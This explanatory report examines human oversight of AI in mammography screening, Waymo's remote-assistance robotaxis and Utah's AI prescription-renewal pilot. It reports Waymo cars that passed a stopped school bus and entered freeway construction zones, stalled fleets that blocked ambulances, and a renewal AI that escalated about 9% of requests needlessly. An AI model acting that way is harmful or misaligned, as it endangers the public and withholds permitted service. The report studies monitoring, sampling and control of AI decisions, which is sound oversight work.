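The meaning of a risk score of 7 varies between screening programmes. ScreenPoint Medical calibrated Transpara to give about 70% of examinations a score of 1 to 7. The share was 76% in the Swedish MASAI trial and 64% in Córdoba, which used the same version of the software. The women in Córdoba were older on average, and many had a different kind of scan that images the breast in layers. If the Swedish programme had left examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread, many more women would have gone without a human reader than its designers expected.

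Scores can also drift within one programme when it changes scanners or begins to screen a different population. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's screening system live in Britain's National Health Service, the data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to recalibrate the threshold. Updating a model can also change its scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one model on Norwegian images. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

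In a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the AI never received 29.1% of the women's images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also rejected 10.4% of the examinations it did receive because they met its exclusion criteria, so it read fewer than two thirds in total. This did little harm while radiologists read everything. In a programme that leaves low-risk images unread, no one would read an examination without a score if the computer treated the missing score as "nothing to report" instead of sending the images to a radiologist.

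Interval cancers would reveal a worsening system, but a year or two late. A programme could instead have radiologists read a random sample of the low-score images, which is a form of aggregate review. Suppose it screens a million women a year, leaves 760,000 examinations unread and samples 5% of them. At MASAI's rate, the radiologists would find seven or eight cancers in 38,000 readings. If the software deteriorated and that rate doubled, they would find about 15, just about enough to notice after a year. A programme a tenth of the size would expect about one cancer before the deterioration and one or two after it, and couldn't tell the difference.

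The share of examinations with low scores offers a faster check because it is available every day, and a sudden change would point to a problem with the scanners or the software. Lång and colleagues are also storing MASAI's images so they can quickly test updated algorithms on cases whose outcome they know, although this won't show how an algorithm performs on images from future scanners.

### How wrong suggestions affect radiologists

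Under exception-based oversight, a radiologist sees an image because the AI has flagged it, so they start with a reason to think something is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that measured how far suggestions can sway a radiologist. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

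| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These numbers probably overstate the danger to patients. A rating one step off counted as an error even if it wouldn't have changed whether the woman was recalled, and the experiment had no condition without suggestions to show how hard the images were.

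In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings, but there were too few of them to conclude that false marks don't affect experts.

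MASAI suggests that experienced radiologists can resist AI flags in real work. They were told to recall all the women in the riskiest 1% except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39%, and the false-positive rate barely rose. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists may come to over-rely on AI as evidence of its safety builds up, just as people in the cockpit experiments grew complacent with consistently reliable automation.

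These findings suggest that a person called in only for difficult cases should be experienced and should look at the image before seeing the AI's marks. Neither measure helps when the AI scores a case too low, because the person isn't called in to read it.

### Endoscopists working without AI

A specialist who gets used to AI may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

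That's a large drop for three months, and critics doubt that AI caused all of it. The study was observational, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres went from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, counting those with AI, and that busier doctors may find less. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, because the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the old rate without AI, although randomised trials have found that such software helps. However, the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

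If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may have looked less carefully because they were used to a computer pointing things out. Reduced attention would be much easier to reverse than lost skill. A randomised study in which some doctors go back to working without AI for a few months could help show which explanation is right.

The lesson for radiologists is uncertain. The Polish doctors still carried out whole colonoscopies, whereas radiologists in an AITIC-style programme would hardly ever see a low-risk image. But a larger share of the images they read would show disease. In MASAI, one in 39 examinations that scored 8 or higher had a detected cancer, compared with one in 164 overall. Reading mostly higher-risk images might keep radiologists good at recognising cancer while they lose some of their sense of how much normal breasts vary, which trainees would have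 less chance to acquire.

This matters most if a programme has to stop using its AI. Córdoba's radiologists would have 2.7 times as much to read as under the AI strategy. Women can safely wait a few extra days for results, but training a radiologist takes years. A programme that lets its staff shrink along with the workload will therefore lose the fallback that MASAI had.

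## Driverless taxis that ask for remote help

Before a company lets a car drive with nobody at the wheel, it usually tests the car with an employee in the driver's seat. The software steers and brakes while the employee watches the road, ready to take over. This test driver is on the loop, much like an airline pilot with the autopilot on, but may have less time to react because a car can hit someone within seconds of a mistake.

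### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and with each switch it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds were left. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and was relying on the test driver to step in.

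The test driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, which the company could have expected from vigilance research. Uber could have checked on its drivers by reviewing video from inside the cars, but rarely did. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

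Taking the driver out of the car gets rid of the bored supervisor. It also means that nobody is watching the road.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis with **remote assistance**, in which a person elsewhere gives the car's software information or advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents don't continuously monitor any car. Oversight is exception-based, and the software selects the exceptions. When it encounters something ambiguous, it sends an agent a question and then decides whether to use the answer. The car controls its own steering and brakes throughout.

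In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars were driving over four million miles a week and giving more than 400,000 rides. The median one-way signal delay between car and agent was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

These delays are short compared with the time a person needs to look at a scene and answer. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. His office published the letter together with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds and nearly 80 metres in five seconds. An agent therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't ask agents to try, so the software has to brake or swerve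 by itself.

Waymo also told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent answers. Many requests are therefore precautions, and making them does little harm as long as agents have time to spare.

A driverless taxi that misreads a situation with high confidence won't ask for remote help. During the San Francisco blackout, the problem was instead that the cars asked too often.

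### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion.

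Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, a fuller account. The city gave its side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic and they have to move it |
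| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire unit, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city gets the largest number of reports about the cars |

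Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others by hand, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some made for ordinary reasons, such as traffic jams. The city thinks its own records miss many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

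While a car waited at an unlit traffic light, the remote agent was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Waymo had designed the system for people to handle exceptions, but for about an hour that evening it worked more like one in which people approve each crossing.

Other forms of help also ran short. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that San Francisco's mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but SFMTA describes a smaller emergency six months earlier in which dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message.

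Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but the delay made the problem worse because suspending a taxi service doesn't clear the streets immediately. Cars still have to finish their trips and park, or drive back to a depot through the same dark intersections.

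### Why 70 agents can be plenty and then far too few

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars ask for help, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour and that an answer takes an agent one minute. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 50 agents busy. With 70 on duty, 20 are free on average. (At Waymo's weekly mileage, this would be one question about every eight miles, which may be far too many.)

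If the cars request help for unrelated reasons, 20 spare agents are ample. One car might meet a badly parked van and another a street party, and the two requests would rarely come at the same moment. The number of agents needed would average 50, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50), so it would exceed 70 well under 1% of the time.

If a single event makes every car request help three times as often, the cars send 9,000 requests an hour, while 70 agents can answer 4,200. The queue grows by 80 cars a minute at first, and after 20 minutes about 1,000 cars are standing still.

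The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars are stuck, each waiting about 23 minutes per request. The 1,400 cars still moving then generate 70 requests a minute, exactly as many as the agents can answer. Real cars might resolve some of their problems while they wait, which would shorten the queue, although the traffic jams they cause might lengthen it again.

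A blackout in one city can produce more requests than the remote agents can handle. If 800 of the 3,000 cars are in the blackout area and the other 2,200 ask for help once an hour as usual, the agents have time for 2,000 requests an hour from the 800. The agents fall behind if each of those cars asks more than once every 24 minutes, which could easily happen when the traffic lights are out. Unless someone sorts the requests by urgency, cars in unaffected cities such as Phoenix will then wait longer too.

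Staffing for the average works only if requests are independent, and a shared cause makes them arrive together. Growth can make this problem worse. With 30,000 cars, an average of 500 agents would be busy, with a standard deviation of about 22. A manager who accepted the same small risk of a queue as before would need about 563 agents, so spare capacity would shrink from 40% of normal demand to about 13%. The larger operation would look more efficient on normal days, but if a shared cause raised requests by a fifth, it would need about 600 agents, more than it had.

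The company could instead hire enough agents for the surge. Handling three times the usual requests would take 150 agents, and 100 of them would normally have nothing to do. An earthquake might multiply requests by ten, which would be too many even for 150 agents.

In a blackout, c in the earlier formula depends on how many other cars need help at the same moment. Even if remote agents promptly answer 99.9% of the cars' questions over a year, nearly all the late answers may fall on the evening of a single blackout, when ambulances are also trying to get through.

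### Fewer questions, or fewer cars

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it gave staff a way to mark a whole region as being without power, so cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, a Waymo director told the city's supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark lights. SFCTA reports that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and built a system for prioritizing urgent problems.

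Marking a region replaces thousands of nearly identical questions with one decision, which a person can make while looking at a map of the outage. But a wrong decision affects every car in the region, and cars will cross some intersections where they would previously have asked a person to confirm. This is probably a reasonable trade, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed.

However, both changes are designed for dark traffic lights. The next surge might come from smoke, a flood or a police operation, so monitoring the agents' workload would help more, whatever the cause of the requests. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it does this in real time. If its agents are overloaded, it adds more, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet has to start early, though, since San Francisco received most of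 its reports after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

Outside experts want regulators to require such preparations. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Smart Cities Dive reported that a paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley proposes requiring companies to join simulated emergencies. San Francisco has asked for similar exercises, held as tabletop sessions and, where necessary, on the road.

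A drill in which 500 test requests arrive within five minutes would show managers how long the queue gets, who notices, and whether anyone feels authorized to suspend the service.

California has so far asked mainly for written procedures. In May 2026 staff at the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. The staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state in August (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff replied that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

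### The school bus in Austin

In the next failure, the car sent a remote agent the right question and got a prompt answer, so more agents wouldn't have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. State law requires drivers in both directions to stop.

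An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Four other drivers had already passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. This time the software correctly stopped the car, and a person overrode it. At UCSF, too, software detected the danger and people dismissed its warning. But several people at UCSF, including the doctor, could have stopped the overdose, while the agent in Michigan was the only person the car contacted.

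Waymo says its software can reject bad advice. This helps if an agent suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, because the sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. It helps much less if the agent misidentifies something, because the software requests help only after failing to identify it. If the software relies on the agent's answer, it repeats any mistake in it, but overriding that answer with its own classification would make the request pointless.

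A better rule would guard more strongly against a wrong "No", which may put a child in front of a moving car, than against a wrong "Yes", which delays the car for a minute or so behind a bus with its lights off. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "No" to this question, or keep the car stationary for as long as its sensors detect an extended stop arm. The second option, a hard block, would occasionally leave a car stuck behind a broken stop arm, and an agent could then escalate the case to a supervisor.

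The agents' accuracy also needs testing. Waymo says it measures whether they answer correctly and how long they take, checks samples of their work and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Planted questions with known answers would be especially useful for testing agents on school buses, because a sample of ordinary requests may contain very few that involve one.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

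In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles and asked how they use remote assistance. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out what he learned. The table combines its figures with the companies' letters.

| Company | Where agents work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can an agent move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | United States | Not given | No |
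| May Mobility | United States | 100–140, up to 500 | No |
| Motional | United States | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | United States | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | United States and the Philippines | 150 or 250 | Only to move a stopped car onto the shoulder, at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Up to 333 | No |

(Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training.)

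Markey's main complaint is that every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests isn't material, since most of them resolve themselves. May Mobility said that companies measure it differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional instead said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those percentages don't show how many requests there are.

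To judge whether 70 agents are enough, a regulator would need one company's normal request rate, the time per answer and the size of past surges. It wouldn't need to compare companies, though they have a point about comparisons. In January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later. In February it published its numbers of agents and cars, but at a hearing in March it refused to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio between them.

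Markey also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them on American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as handling collisions, to a team in the United States. A licence is a reasonable minimum for someone who has to recognise a school bus stop, but the Austin case is weak evidence for requiring one because that agent was in Michigan.

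His worry about delay is also less convincing than it looks. The research he cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and he acknowledges that nobody has established a threshold for remote advice. In Austin the bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. His strongest finding is that all seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's followed it.

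### The crash record and the freeway ban

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers. In its February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo reported that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

The comparison tests the whole arrangement, including the agents, and it's a strong argument against putting a bored test driver back in every car. But it counts only crashes, so it leaves out the delayed ambulance and the school bus. It is also stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, which are much rarer per mile. And because it pools all of Waymo's driving, a good average can hide a type of road or situation that the cars handle badly.

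On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because workers and equipment are present in such zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

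Later that month, Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

The ban is an example of aggregate review by an outside body. Nobody at the DMV could have stopped the first car from entering the closure, but the agency could look at several incidents together and bar the taxis from the roads where they happened, while letting them continue in the city. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Because the first fix evidently didn't work, the DMV has good reason to ask for more than a software update and Waymo's assurance.

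### When stopping is safe

When a driverless vehicle can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. For one car on a quiet street, stopping is usually a good choice, because a stationary taxi mostly inconveniences the people behind it, while a collision can kill someone. Waymo's software therefore waits when it can't confirm that an intersection is safe.

The case for stopping weakens when many cars do it at once. A second stalled car may block the street that the first left open, and one of a hundred may stop in front of a fire station. The event that makes the cars stop also makes the city need ambulances. The harm from each stop therefore depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing, which a car's software can't account for if it treats every stop as a separate event.

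The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry's technical standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the category for vehicles that can manage their own failures. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, which they can't do if they take whichever request is next in the queue.

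Moving can be dangerous too. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Staying still would have been much better. Cars therefore shouldn't follow a fixed rule to always clear the road, which would repeat this mistake, or to always stop, which would repeat the problems seen in the blackout.

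Where a car stops matters more than how quickly it stops, unless someone is underneath or in front of it. If a traffic light is out, the car can usually cross as it would at a four-way stop and park on the next block. On a freeway, the equivalent is to stop on the shoulder. Because a car might stop in the lane next to the shoulder instead, Waymo has a tool, so far unused, for moving it at 2 mph.

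Waymo's cars already had part of this ability during the blackout. The company told Markey that a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds somewhere suitable to pull over. In San Francisco the connection worked but nobody answered, and some cars stayed at the intersection. With a time limit, a car would treat an unanswered request like a lost connection. After a minute, for example, it would look for somewhere to park if its sensors showed a clear path. The agents would then have a queue of parked cars, which could safely wait until morning.

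## AI renewal of prescriptions in Utah

A wrong prescription renewal is harder to notice than a stuck driverless taxi because it looks just like a right one. The patient picks up the usual pills, and any harm may take months to appear and may never be connected with the renewal. This makes it hard to learn how often an AI system that renews prescriptions makes a serious mistake (f in the earlier formula). Utah is trying to find out by requiring a doctor to approve every renewal at first, then removing that requirement in stages.

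Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The pilot had already gone live in December, according to Deseret News (2026).

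### What the AI can renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The office can temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, but patients who are harmed can still sue.

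The AI can renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes vitamin D, antihistamines, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. The pilot is for people with chronic conditions who are stable on their treatment, according to Medical Economics (2026). A renewal costs the patient $4 (Mondaq, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

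A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with a national prescription database. The chatbot then asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the lab tests that are due.

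The AI recommends a renewal if the patient's answers fit the clinical guidelines and otherwise escalates the case to a Doctronic doctor. It should also escalate when the information conflicts, such as when the database has a newer prescription with a different dose, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor, so escalation doesn't depend only on the AI.

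### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | Renewal decisions a doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | All | After the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% | Monthly |

In phase one, the doctor is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. In phase two, the AI issues renewals by default, and the doctor can prevent harm only if they read the case soon enough. The agreement sets no deadline for reading it. If a doctor reads a 30-day renewal the next day and phones the patient, the patient won't have taken most of the pills. That is soon enough to prevent harm from a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, but perhaps not from a dangerous interaction on the first day.

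Two published accounts of these phases differ from the signed agreement. Mondaq describes a threshold of 250 renewals for each drug class, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. Because the drug list has nine classes, Mondaq's version would require 2,250 reviewed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and sampling starts only in phase three. The office can amend the plan in writing, but state officials' description of the phases in April 2026 still matched the signed terms.

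The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. Utah's second renewal pilot, with Legion, is stricter. It covers only psychiatric drugs, and doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

A pass mark would make the decision to move on harder to fudge, but 250 cases are too few for a reliable test. An AI system that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a one in eight chance of scoring above 98%.

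Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The original 12-month term ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot on 1 December as still running under its agreement. The state has presumably granted the one extension the terms allow. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah has also announced more clinical pilots, including one for acne care, and brought in outside evaluators.

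### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The headline percentages have different denominators, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* helps identify. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Percentage | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 72% of requests | 720 |
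| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 6% of recommended renewals | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 3% of recommended renewals | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a doctor** | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Doctor called it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

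So the AI was overly cautious in about 9% of all requests. The office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

The 97% figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors judged appropriate. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the second doctors had reviewed every case and been as strict as the first, they would presumably have doubted some that the first doctors approved, amounting to another 6% of all recommended renewals. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85%.

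This calculation also implies that two doctors would agree with each other about 88% of the time, close to the 91% for the first doctor and the AI. That fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Some of the 9% disagreement between the first doctor and the AI may therefore reflect ordinary differences between doctors. If the two pilots count agreement in the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

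Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 200 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 144, and the 91% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 3% that neither doctor approved would be about four patients. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent review.

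### What a run of clean cases proves

The earlier 3/n rule for clean records comes from a short calculation. Suppose that every renewal has the same chance p of being seriously wrong, and that a reviewer would always recognise a bad one. The chance that n renewals in a row are all fine is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

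Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**.

After 250 cases with no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,000 such cases, it could be as high as 0.3%. If the AI then renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, it could make up to 1,200 serious mistakes a year at the first rate and 300 at the second.

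The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But a fairly good system can also produce a clean record. An AI that averages one serious mistake per 1,000 renewals has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without any. If a single mistake turns up in the first 250 cases, the upper limit rises from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

The rule also assumes the cases are independent, but Doctronic's founders say many patients come back to renew a second or third drug. Ten renewals for one person provide less evidence than one renewal for each of ten people.

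Pooling the drugs causes a bigger problem, because a mistaken renewal of vitamin D will rarely hurt anyone, while a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. If ten of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are fine, the serious-mistake rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it overshoots slightly when n is small.) Phase one as Mondaq describes it, with 250 renewals per class, would have tested the dangerous drugs much better.

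### What a monthly sample can find

In phase three, doctors will read 5–10% of renewals. If they pick 10% at random, the sample has a 90% chance of missing any given bad renewal, and a 0.9ᵏ chance of missing all k bad renewals. The AI therefore has to issue about 29 bad renewals before there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one. With a 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, it has to issue 59.

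Those figures assume that the doctor recognises every bad renewal they read. If doctors miss half of them, a 10% sample catches only as many as a 5% sample reviewed without mistakes, and the number is again 59.

This takes longer when mistakes are rarer. If one renewal in 200 is bad, 29 bad renewals occur within about 5,800, and the sample is a reasonable safeguard. If one in 10,000 is bad, it takes 290,000 renewals. Random sampling is much less likely to find rare faults than common ones, even when the rare faults are severe.

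Doctronic could make the same number of reviews more useful by changing how it selects renewals for review. If blood thinners make up 5% of renewals, doctors could review all of those and still have half of a 10% sample left for other drugs. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases, which the agreement also requires, is less useful for finding missed faults because it covers patients the AI had already sent to a doctor.

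The agreement also provides for a language model to check every conversation. A monitor that detected only half of the bad renewals would have a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the first five such renewals. But it reads the same conversation as the AI that approved the renewal and may well miss the same problems. It would also raise false alarms, like the prescribing alerts that hospital doctors learn to dismiss.

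### Why agreement with doctors doesn't rule out harm

The reviewing doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out something important, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

A policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains that the prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but doesn't reliably show lab results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. For example, a patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since the last prescription without causing symptoms. If the patient tells the chatbot that all is well, the AI recommends the usual dose of metformin and the doctor agrees after reading the conversation, the renewal would count towards the 91%.

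The office acknowledges that the gap matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. An emergency doctor may also lack the full record but can examine the patient.

Doctors may also agree with the AI because they have already seen its recommendation, as research on automation bias would predict. Doctronic could test for this by having some doctors decide before they see the recommendation.

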